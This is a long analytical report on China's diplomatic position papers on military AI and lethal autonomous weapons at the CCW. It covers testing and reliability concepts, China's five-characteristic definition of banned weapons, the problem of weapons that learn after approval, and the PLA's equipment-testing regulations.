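# Testing and reliability in China's diplomatic position papers on military AI

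## The weapons convention, China's papers and the basic terms of testing

Since 2016 Chinese diplomats have submitted short papers on autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI) to meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Several concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are, roughly, weapons that can find and attack targets without a person directing each step. States dispute the exact definition, and China's is narrow. A 2021 paper deals more broadly with every military use of AI. In these papers China asks that such weapons be reliable, controllable and under human control, but it says little about how to test for these qualities.

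### The convention and its expert group

The CCW bans or restricts weapons that states believe cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions, such as how states join and add new rules. The rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which states join separately. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. By July 2023, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 126 states had joined the convention but only 97 had joined the protocol on leftover explosives. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers matters most for the debate on autonomous weapons, because states banned those lasers before anyone had used them.

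Any party to the CCW may propose a further protocol, but the parties decide by consensus. Angela Kane, a former head of UN disarmament affairs, explained for the Carnegie Council that a single objecting state can block a decision or a mandate for talks, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution urging progress on rules for LAWS, with 156 states in favour. China abstained and the United States and Russia voted against, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) recounts. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either the United States or Russia could have blocked the resolution alone. A year later, at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is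 unsettled, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years and ordinary meetings in between. Talks on autonomous weapons began with an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since 2017. Despite the group's name, its members speak for their governments, and all the convention's parties may take part. In 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that existing law applies to these technologies. For 2024 and 2025 the parties asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. Digital Watch reproduces this mandate in *GGE on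 lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The chair's successive drafts of those elements are known as the rolling text. The group can only make recommendations to the parties, who decide whether to adopt them.

Whatever they decide will add to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions in attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also obliges each party, including China, to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances, a check called legal review. Each state designs its own procedure, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, holds that reviewers must examine all the relevant empirical information, including a weapon's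 "actual performance". Reviewers therefore depend on test results to judge whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants.

### China's papers, 2016 to 2025

Six Chinese papers bear on the subject.

- December 2016, for the Fifth Review Conference. In the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) China dealt with LAWS alone. It doubted that such weapons could distinguish civilians from soldiers and supported a binding protocol on their use, similar to the one on blinding lasers.
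- April 2018, for a session of the GGE. This paper too concerned LAWS. It introduced the five characteristics by which China defines them, as Kania (2018) described in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.
- 13 December 2021, for the Sixth Review Conference. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers all military applications of AI, not only weapons. According to the state news agency Xinhua, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it the country's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW.
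- July 2022, for a session of the GGE. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) returned to LAWS and proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones. The official UN version bears the date 9 August.
- 16 November 2022, for the annual meeting of the parties, a date that Xinhua (2022) gives. In this paper, on the ethical governance of AI, China (2022) addressed research, use and regulation in general, civilian as well as military.
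- November 2025, again for the annual meeting. China's *Working paper* (2025) is mostly about the convention itself and mine clearance. Its one paragraph on military AI refers back to the 2021 paper and the ethics paper as China's proposals.

The Lieber Institute found no new Chinese working papers in the GGE's consultations as of early 2026, so these six remain the basis for judging China's written positions there.

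A short passage in the 2021 paper matters most for testing. In it, the Foreign Ministry asks countries to keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI technologies and their own capacity to assess them. The ministry adds that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", with efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time", meaning that a person can halt the weapon while it is operating. "Controllability", the capacity of people to direct, limit and stop a system, is a clearer term than "manageability", and the ethics paper uses "controllable" in what is evidently the same set phrase.

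Other references to evaluation are brief. China comes closest to discussing testing in the ethics paper, where it says governments should strengthen evaluation before use and have developers gradually make AI "verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy". But that passage covers AI products and services in general and sets no threshold for them to meet. In the July 2022 paper, which is about weapons, China encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for two of the five characteristics but proposes none.

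Position papers and working papers are not legally binding, even on the governments that write them. A position paper states a government's view. The UN gives a working paper a document number and circulates it, but no one votes on it. A protocol, by contrast, creates duties under international law for the states that join it.

China has been free to change its stated policy on a treaty, and has done so several times since 2016 without breaching any obligation. In 2016 it supported a binding protocol. The April 2018 paper, by Kania's account, no longer included that support, yet within days the Chinese delegation announced a desire to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. By October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was backing a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after agreement on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover.

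In the 2021 paper, the Foreign Ministry phrases its demands as things that "countries need to" do. The paper does not describe what China's own armed forces do, so it cannot be read as a report on Chinese practice. The papers are still worth reading closely because a text adopted by consensus requires China's assent, and they are the best public guide to the wording China will accept. Other delegations can also quote them to Chinese diplomats in disputes over a draft.

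### Who speaks and who tests

Arms control diplomats from the Foreign Ministry speak for China in Geneva, and one of them, Li Song, presented both the 2021 paper and the ethics paper. Equipment testing falls under the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The commission issues its own regulations on testing and does not answer to the Foreign Ministry. The military may well help draft the papers, as defence ministries do in many countries. Even so, the papers' statements about reliability are statements of policy, not results from trials.

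It is hard to tell from outside how far China's diplomats and military agree. Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, noted that on 13 April 2018, the day the delegation in Geneva called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. She warned that there may be "daylight" between the diplomacy and the military's approach. The timing is weaker evidence of a contradiction than it first appears, because the delegation had stressed that its ban would cover only use, and a contest is part of development. But it shows that a military body can run its own evaluations of autonomy while the diplomats are proposing limits.

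Kania also gave a reason to expect some agreement. The PLA prizes centralised control in its command culture, and she thought a force reluctant to give its own officers much latitude would be unlikely to want machines it could not control. If she is right, the military has its own reasons to want systems that are "controllable", as the diplomats put it. But her judgement was about institutional habits, and it does not establish whether a given drone stops when its operator orders it to. Outsiders cannot learn that from China's legal reviews either. The Lieber Institute says that China offers little visibility into them and that other major powers are much the same.

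### The terms of testing

Engineers have separate terms for several things that a diplomat might call "making sure it works". For example, a drone that must recognise military vehicles from the air might have a specification, the written list of what the builder must deliver, that requires it to identify at least 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly in daylight from a height of 1,000 metres.

Verification is the check that the builder has met the specification. Testers park 100 vehicles of known types in a field, fly the drone over them at 1,000 metres on a clear day and count the right answers. With 96 correct, the drone has met the requirement in this trial, although a careful tester would want more than one flight before trusting the figure. (Diplomats use the same word for something else, namely checking whether states are keeping to a treaty. Here it has the engineers' meaning.)

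Validation checks that the system does what its users need. The unit that receives the drone may have to find army trucks at dusk, under camouflage netting, on a road full of farmers' trucks. Because whoever wrote the specification left out these conditions, the drone can pass verification and fail validation even though the builder did nothing wrong. This is a serious difficulty for autonomous weapons because the hardest requirements to meet, such as sparing a civilian who behaves unexpectedly, are also the hardest to write down in advance.

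Test and evaluation has two parts. The test is a trial that produces data, and the evaluation uses those data to judge whether the system meets its requirements and suits its use. The same test result can be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. An error rate of 4 in 100 may be acceptable in a scout drone if an analyst looks at every picture before anyone acts on it. If the drone carries a warhead and attacks whatever it recognises as a target, those 4 errors could be attacks on buses. A statement that a system has been tested therefore means little unless one knows what use it was evaluated for.

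Reliability, in engineering, is a probability: the chance that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. If *T* is the time until the first failure, the reliability at time *t* is

R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the failure comes later than *t*. Suppose the drone makes 100 flights of two hours each, in daylight, and completes 90 of them without a failure. The estimate of its reliability is 0.9 for two hours in daylight. That number does not carry over to a flight of four hours, or to a flight at night.

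The reliability figure also depends on what the testers count as a failure. If they count only engine trouble and lost radio links, a drone that mistakes every bus for a tank can have a reliability of 1. For the figure to cover recognition, they have to include recognition in the function and decide how many mistakes make a flight a failure. So anyone who calls a weapon reliable in the engineering sense should state the function, the time, the conditions and the probability.

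China's papers supply none of the four. Other states' diplomats write in the same general terms, and a short paper for a treaty meeting is not the place for a test plan. But the papers do make claims that could be true or false of a real weapon. "Human suspension at any time" is true of a drone only if a halt order can reach it and take effect throughout its flight, even while an enemy is jamming the radio link. The person in charge really controls a weapon only if they have enough information and time to decide differently from the machine.

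The question is what somebody would have to test for the papers' words to be true, and whether Chinese technical authors describe such tests. These authors are officers, engineers and academics in China's military and defence industry who write on evaluation. Without published trial results, their articles are about as close as an outsider can get to the testers. An article shows what its author thinks testing requires, and perhaps which problems the field has noticed, but it doesn't show the trials of any particular weapon.

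## China's line between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons

China would ban an autonomous weapon only if it had all five of these characteristics: it is lethal, it operates without people, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The Chinese delegation gave this list to the GGE in April 2018 as a definition of LAWS, and again in July 2022 as a description of "unacceptable" weapons. Testers could in principle check a real machine for each characteristic, but it is hard to say what the tests for several of them would look like.

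### The five characteristics

In the 2022 working paper China describes them as follows:

- Lethality: the weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
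- Evolution: through contact with its surroundings the weapon learns by itself and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

Autonomy and impossibility of termination overlap, but people may still be able to stop a weapon that operates without them. For example, an officer can switch off an air-defence battery that has been left on automatic overnight.

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reproduces the 2018 wording, which is nearly identical to that of 2022. The list's purpose changed, however. In 2018 it defined LAWS, so a weapon that lacked any one of the characteristics was not a LAWS and fell outside the talks. In 2022 it described one class within a larger group of autonomous weapons, which left room for a second class, the "acceptable" weapons. China added that this classification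 would not hamper further discussion of what LAWS are.

A more important change came earlier, between 2016 and 2018. In its 2016 paper, China treated difficulty telling soldiers from civilians as a fault of LAWS in general. Since 2018, indiscriminate killing has been one of the conditions a weapon must meet to fall in the category China proposes to ban, so a weapon that tells soldiers from civilians reasonably well is now outside that category, however little control people have over it.

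Other states have used parts of the list. The Dutch definition of 2017, which Taddeo and Blanchard also give, covers weapons that select and engage targets on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack after launch. France wrote in 2016 that LAWS did not yet exist, would have no human supervision at all and would most likely learn by themselves. But the French text also describes a self-learning weapon that picks its targets in full compliance with IHL. Such a weapon falls outside China's list because it does not kill indiscriminately.

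### A ban only where all five are present

Let L, A, N, I and E stand for the five characteristics in the order above, with N for "no way to terminate". A weapon *w* is unacceptable when

U(w) = L(w) ∧ A(w) ∧ N(w) ∧ I(w) ∧ E(w),

where ∧ means "and". The weapon escapes the ban as soon as one of the five is false:

not U(w) = not L(w) ∨ not A(w) ∨ not N(w) ∨ not I(w) ∨ not E(w),

where ∨ means "or". Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, and the ban would apply to one of them.

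China writes in its 2022 paper that states could consider prohibiting systems "with all of the five characteristics". Read strictly, this makes the five together enough for a ban but does not make each one necessary. The Chinese delegation settled the point at the meeting on 25 July 2022, after Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could allow non-lethal weapons. According to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, China replied that nobody could single out one of the five features and that they belonged together.

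China also says the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" these five. Adding a sixth characteristic on the same terms would make the ban cover fewer weapons, although the phrase sounds as if it would widen the ban, because a weapon would need all six characteristics to be banned. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes this as a standard approach in the literature, in which writers make a definition more demanding by adding constraints.

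IHL already forbids the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and every weapon in China's unacceptable class is indiscriminate by definition. A ban on using these weapons would therefore forbid almost nothing that is lawful today. It could still be useful, since a treaty might also forbid making or keeping them, and a ban on a specific class of weapons is easier to invoke than a general principle.

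The expert group's own draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), joins its conditions with "or", so any one of them is enough to prohibit a weapon's use. In the 18 December version, states may not use LAWS that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. A separate clause prohibits using LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. That clause might well cover a weapon that nobody could stop and that kept learning in unexpected ways, even if it recognised civilians well.

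### From a protocol on use to "when the conditions are mature"

China backed a binding protocol on LAWS in 2016 without offering a definition of them. It called a definition the precondition for everything else and listed "levels of autonomy and criteria for their determination" among the core issues. The protocol was to deal with "issues related to the use of LAWS", which might have meant a ban or only restrictions. China's model was the protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer those weapons but not to develop them.

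Pytlak (2018) reported in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* that China presented the five characteristics of its definition during the debate of 9 and 10 April 2018. On 13 April, China called for a ban on use, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty, then put it on a list of 26 states in favour of a ban. According to Wareham (2018) in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of the meeting, the campaign asked what the ban would cover, and the Chinese delegation said it would not cover development or production.

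A ban on use alone would still let a state design, build and stockpile a weapon and test it on a range. Under the 2025 rolling text, states are also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they cannot use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures.

In 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs demanded human control and human suspension. A year later, China treated both as features of acceptable autonomous weapons. For weapons with all five characteristics, it said that the international community "could consider" the example of the blinding-laser protocol and work towards "a legal instrument to prohibit such weapons systems". This wording no longer limits the ban to use. But China did not say that the ban would cover development, and the blinding-laser model suggests that it would not.

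China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (October 2025) uses the phrase "when the conditions are mature". A Chinese statement from 2024 had already used a similar phrase, "when conditions are ripe", as the Lieber Institute article notes. Both make a binding instrument wait until states agree on definitions and scope. Because the CCW works by consensus, any party, including China, can keep those conditions from being met by not agreeing to a definition.

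China's working paper of November 2025 does not mention the five characteristics, the two classes or a ban. In it, China calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and hopes for "substantive progress as soon as possible". The omissions are not enough to conclude that China has withdrawn its position. In his Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako found that China still required all five characteristics in its contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions. The Review Conference of November 2026 did not show whether China would insist on this condition, because opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to keep a promise of binding rules out of the decision.

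### Sorting particular weapons

Four kinds of weapon illustrate China's line between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons. The first two are loitering munitions, which are drones with warheads that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it. One kind has a radio link through which an operator can call off the attack, and the other has none. The third is a ship's close-in defence gun, which uses radar to shoot down incoming missiles in the last seconds before impact. This happens too fast for a sailor to approve each burst, but the crew can switch the gun off. The fourth is a hypothetical swarm of armed drones that retrains its recognition software in the field on its own camera footage and obeys a recall order.

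| Weapon | Lethal | No human intervention | No way to stop it | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Class in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with abort link | Yes | No | No | No | No | Acceptable, while the link works |
| Loitering munition without a link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Ship's close-in gun | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No | Acceptable |
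| Swarm that retrains in the field | Yes | Arguable | No | No | Possibly | Unclear |

The table is based on the assumption that each weapon recognises its proper targets well enough to comply with IHL, which someone would have to establish by testing. On that assumption, the ban applies to none of them.

The gun is the easiest case for China. In its 2022 paper, China asks the GGE to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. The gun is defensive and used against equipment, the milder category in each case. Whether it operates without "human intervention and control" depends on whether one stresses "intervention" or "control". Nobody intervenes during an engagement of a few seconds, but the crew has control in the sense that it can stop the firing.

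An off switch is enough to take a weapon out of the unacceptable class. Kania pointed out in 2018 that a system with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction would not count as a LAWS under China's definition. At the meeting that April, Switzerland argued that states should not exclude a weapon from the discussion because it has an off switch or can change from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operation.

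The munition without a link belongs to neither class. China describes acceptable weapons as "always under human control" and explains this by three conditions. People can use the weapon in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" (M), they can suspend it at any time (S), and it complies with the basic principles of IHL (H). In symbols,

K(w) = M(w) ∧ S(w) ∧ H(w).

China's definitions of acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons leave some weapons unclassified. For example, a munition that cannot be recalled is not acceptable, because humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon. But if the munition can distinguish a tank from a bus and does not learn, it is not unacceptable either, because an unacceptable weapon must be indiscriminate and able to evolve through learning.

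China proposes to sort autonomous weapons into "two categories", but some weapons may fit neither. The paper's text supports two readings of how to treat them. One is that the description of the acceptable category is binding, so no state should deploy such a weapon even though no treaty would ban it. The other is that the ban is the only firm limit and everything else is open to regulation. Mako takes the second reading, under which a weapon that misses any of the five criteria may have autonomy as long as "appropriate" human involvement remains.

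China could have worded its two categories so that no weapon fell between them. According to Acheson, seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed in July 2022 to ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate "other" lethal weapons with autonomy. The word "other" means that any lethal weapon with autonomy that escapes the ban is regulated. China could have defined unacceptable weapons as all those that are not acceptable, but this would have made the ban very wide. It could instead have defined acceptable weapons as all those outside the ban, but it would then have had to call a weapon that nobody can stop acceptable.

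A munition with an abort link falls between the unacceptable and acceptable classes whenever jamming cuts the link and the weapon flies on. Tests of the abort function, and of how the weapon behaves when it loses its link, are therefore especially important for the acceptable class.

### What a tester would measure

Lethality is the most familiar quantity, and weapons engineers can measure blast and fragments to estimate the radius within which a given share of people would die. But China gives no figure for a "sufficient" payload, and a small drone with a few dozen grams of explosive can kill the person it hits. Acheson notes that civil society groups at the GGE have also argued that lethality depends on how, where and when someone uses a weapon, which measuring the warhead can't show.

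To test for autonomy, testers could record every human input from the start of a task to its end, then repeat the task with the operator's hands off the controls. They would first have to decide when the task starts. If it includes choosing the area and launching the weapon, people always take part, so no weapon has the characteristic, while many existing missiles have it if the task starts after launch. The 2025 rolling text partly settles this by stating that a weapon can still be a LAWS when a human operator sets its target parameters, but China's text has no such rule.

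According to a record of the GGE's 2018 discussions quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, a general threshold based on technical criteria alone could be difficult to define, because autonomy is a spectrum and different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. China's 2022 call for evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution therefore concerns a real problem.

Testers send a weapon halt orders to find out whether anyone can terminate it. The unacceptable class requires that there be "no way to terminate" the weapon, so a single successful halt is enough to take it out of that class. A weapon that stopped after only one halt order in a hundred would escape the ban, but it would fail the requirement that people can suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time".

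Indiscriminate killing has a similar problem. Testers would show the weapon military and civilian objects and count how often it attacks each. Taken literally, a weapon that kills regardless of its targets attacks both equally often:

P(attack | civilian) = P(attack | military).

Suppose a munition attacks 95 per cent of the tanks it detects and 30 per cent of the buses. Because its attacks depend on the type of target, it lacks the characteristic China describes. Yet no commander could lawfully send it over a road with civilian traffic. A usable criterion would need to set a maximum rate of attacks on civilian objects in a stated setting, and China's description contains no rate.

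### Learning after approval

Evolution is the characteristic most peculiar to AI. It means that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings, and that its functions and capabilities expand beyond what people expected. Nobody could show that a weapon had exceeded expectations unless someone had written them down before it went into service. Testers would also need to know whose expectations apply, because a designer, a legal reviewer and a pilot may expect quite different things from the same drone.

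A tester could at least measure how far a weapon has changed. She keeps a frozen copy of its software from the day of approval. After a month in the field she runs the old and the new copy on the same set of recorded scenes and computes

D = (scenes on which the two copies decide differently) / (all scenes).

If D is zero, the learning has not changed any decision on those scenes. If D is 0.05, one decision in twenty has changed, and she has to check which ones. D would not reveal a new ability that the old scenes did not require, so she would also need trials outside the original specification.

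China's wording leaves out the more ordinary danger that a weapon will get worse as it learns. A drone that learns in the field and starts mistaking buses for tanks has not expanded its capabilities, so it has not "evolved" in China's sense, even though its test results are out of date.

Modern recognition software makes decisions using parameters, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. If a drone correctly identifies 96 of 100 vehicles in a trial, the result is evidence about the parameters it had that day. Those parameters change when the drone learns. Because the drone uses the same parameters for many kinds of scene, an adjustment that helps it at dusk can harm it at noon, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. An enemy who knows the drone is learning can also feed it decoys.

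The cost of starting again is easy to work out. Suppose the testers want to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon wrongly attacks in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters with civilian vehicles. If it makes no mistake in *n* independent trials, they need

0.99^n ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 299. After an update the count goes back to zero, unless they can show that the change was too small to matter. If twenty drones in a swarm each learn from what they have seen, there are soon twenty different versions, and the same confidence in each takes 5,980 trials. If they update every night, the testers never catch up.

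Armies still have a reason to want weapons that learn. France argued in 2016 that nobody could realistically program every scenario of a military operation in advance, so LAWS would probably learn by themselves. It also concluded that they would be unpredictable. Nigeria warned the GGE in July 2022 that weapons capable of "self-evolution" would hinder human control.

The safest remedy is to freeze the model's parameters in the field. The weapon gathers data, engineers retrain the software at a base, and testers approve the new version before anyone loads it. The army then has to wait for each improvement, which is a disadvantage if the enemy has changed its camouflage. A weapon with fixed parameters can still change its behavior by storing maps or remembering earlier encounters, and China does not say whether that would count as learning. The alternative is to let the weapon learn within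 set limits and test it again on a schedule, or whenever a measure such as D passes a threshold.

Both remedies need a strong testing organisation. Chinese defence experts doubt that the PLA has one, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They appear worried about military standards, testing and evaluation practices that are not robust enough, and how the military collects, manages and analyses data. These concerns are about testing in general, not learning weapons in particular. But repeated testing would put the most strain on these weak points, because it requires fresh data from the field and a standard for deciding when a change is large enough to matter.

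The 2025 rolling text would regulate learning. States should ensure that a LAWS cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The clause covers every LAWS, including those that people can stop and that discriminate well, so it would apply to the swarm in the table, which China's ban would not cover. The clause still leaves a gap, because mission parameters are presumably limits like those the draft lists just before it, on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. A drone could keep to all of these while learning to identify tanks differently.

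A second clause, under which states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects, may cover that case. The draft does not specify whether a change the weapon makes to itself counts as a modification. In early 2026 some participants objected that AI systems are continuously updated, and there was concern about the word "significantly", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

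At the session that began on 31 August 2026, states were still debating which adjective should describe a change to a weapon that requires a new review. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting, Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about "substantial". The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it called the more familiar standard in legal review, and Mozambique agreed. Ukraine wanted to keep the duty to review modified weapons separate from the duty to review new ones, as a safeguard against misuse. None of these delegations specified how to measure such a change. For a weapon that learns, the choice of adjective determines how often its approval expires, and a tester would need something like a maximum value of D to apply any of the three words.

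### The charge of deliberate ambiguity

Within days of China's April 2018 announcement, Kania saw "a degree of strategic ambiguity" in China's papers and an apparent preference for keeping options open. She thought a ban on weapons with the five characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise all others, including fully autonomous ones. One possible motive she named was the PLA's tradition of "legal warfare", which uses law to constrain an opponent. Another was to put pressure on the United States and other democracies whose publics care more about the issue. She had no document showing that either was China's intent.

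Her best evidence is a comparison with the PLA's vocabulary. A 2011 military dictionary defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Taddeo and Blanchard present this as a rival definition of LAWS, which goes too far, because the dictionary defines a broader term and was published years before the talks. The comparison is still useful because a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets does not kill regardless of targets. Read literally, then, a weapon that meets the dictionary's definition can't also meet the diplomats' definition of LAWS.

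Eight years later Mako called China's position "undeniably comfortable". He argues that requiring all five characteristics draws "a remarkably narrow line" and leaves out many capabilities that China is developing and that could still fall short of IHL in practice. He names no particular Chinese weapon. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) examined official, military and academic Chinese sources and identified the "strategic use of ambiguity", a way to balance international cooperation with national security, as one of three principles in the country's debate. Their finding makes it less likely that the vagueness is accidental, although a pattern across a whole debate doesn't establish what the drafters of one list intended.

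Members of the Chinese delegation to the GGE, interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), did not regard China's definition as narrow. They said technology was advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight at all could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

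Part of this reply has become more plausible since 2018, because machines that act for long periods without a person are now far more common. But the reply is about autonomy, and perhaps evolution, while the ban applies only to weapons that also cannot be stopped and that kill regardless of their targets. Better recognition software makes weapons more discriminate, and so less likely to fit the definition. It is also hard to see why an army would want a weapon that it could not call off and that might attack its own troops. Kania herself expected the PLA to insist on control. Weapons could come to fit the definition by accident, if they lost their communication links and learned badly, but the delegates did not make that argument.

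"Ambiguity" and "narrowness" are also different complaints, and the evidence for them differs. China has been fairly open about wanting a narrow ban. In its 2022 paper, China says that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and that autonomy at some steps of an attack need not have indiscriminate effects. The narrowness cannot be an oversight, because China kept all five conditions after hearing the Swiss objection about off switches in 2018 and the Canadian question about lethality in 2022.

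The ambiguity lies in the terms "sufficient" and "human expectations", and in the weapons that belong to neither class. Outsiders can't tell from the papers whether China left these points open on purpose or because its diplomats had no better answer. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* says of the 2021 position paper that documents of this kind give little insight into how the PLA views the ethics of military AI. China could remove much of the doubt without changing its policy by stating which class a munition without an abort link belongs to, or by proposing a criterion for evolution, as it has encouraged others to do.

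## How Chinese military equipment is tested, and what AI changes

The PLA has a standing procedure for deciding whether new equipment, including radars, tanks and drones, is good enough to issue to troops. If the papers' statements about reliability and human control affect Chinese weapons at all, they probably do so through this procedure.

### The 2022 rules

Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, signed the current regulations on equipment testing (军队装备试验鉴定规定) in February 2022. According to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), a short Xinhua notice, they have 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that Xi also signed them that day, and translates the title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment".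 "Appraisal" means the official judgement that follows a test. Xinhua called the regulations the fundamental rule for testing and appraisal, but its notice gives no pass marks and does not mention AI.

Chinese official media, as reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, said the regulations stress "efficient, combat-oriented tests" over the whole life of the equipment, in line with the trend towards "informatisation and intelligentisation". "Intelligentisation" is the PLA's word for bringing AI and other advanced technologies into warfare, so the regulations were written with AI in mind, at least as a direction of development. The order came two months after the Foreign Ministry submitted its 2021 position paper, though nothing public links the two texts.

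Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang think tank in Beijing, told SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the regulations' main purpose was "to let the PLA make the final decision", since the PLA is the consumer. According to Zhou's account in ThePrint's *China's PLA now has more say in weapon development, procurement*, arms companies used to persuade the military to buy products whether it needed them or not, because the military had orders to protect jobs in the industry. H. S. Panag, the retired Indian general who wrote that column, thinks this arrangement worked fairly well while Chinese firms were mostly copying moderately sophisticated Russian equipment, but failed once the PLA wanted advanced systems.

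Zhou is an outside analyst and does not speak for the commission, but his explanation fits an aim that Chinese officials had already made public. On 1 October 2019, the PLA's news site published an interview on equipment policy (81.cn, 2019). The interviewee spoke of lifelong responsibility for quality and of building a test and appraisal system that ensures equipment suits real combat.

Who controls the test matters more when the product contains AI. A company can't easily make a gun barrel look better than it is if the army measures it. But a company that trains recognition software and also chooses the test pictures can greatly inflate its score, even unintentionally, by choosing pictures that resemble the ones it trained on.

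Xi has since signed revised regulations on the research that precedes testing. The 49 articles took effect on 1 March 2025 and include rules on quality control and acceptance procedures, according to China Daily's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

### Three stages and two approvals

Chinese test engineers commonly describe three stages of testing, with an approval decision after each of the first two. The 2022 notice does not list the stages.

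| Stage | What the testers want to know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test (性能试验) | Whether the equipment meets its technical specification | State appraisal (状态鉴定), which confirms the design |
| Operational test (作战试验) | Whether troops can carry out their mission with it in conditions close to combat | Approval for fielding (列装定型) |
| In-service assessment (在役考核) | How well it works in the units that own it | Improvements, and advice for later purchases |

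In engineers' terms, the performance test is close to verification and the operational test to validation.

Wang (2019), in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, an article on how foreign militaries test electronic-warfare equipment, defines an operational test as one that takes place in an environment close to a real battlefield, against opposition, and assesses both how effective the equipment is in its mission and how suitable it is. Wang, who worked at PLA Unit 91776 in Beijing, argues that jammers and similar equipment need such tests more than most, because their value depends on what an opponent does. A radio jammer that works perfectly against a passive receiver may be useless against one that changes frequency. The same is true of recognition software that an enemy is trying to fool. Wang recommended that China improve the theory, regulations, management, facilities and staffing of these tests.

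Operational testing was still new to parts of the Chinese military around 2020. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment*, a Chinese article from that year, describes such testing as newly required for space equipment and extremely difficult. The article draws on American practice for solutions, such as testing a system level by level and combining computer models with trials of real hardware. Yang, He and colleagues at the Xi'an Research Institute of High-Tech also studied a century of US military testing reforms to draw lessons for China.

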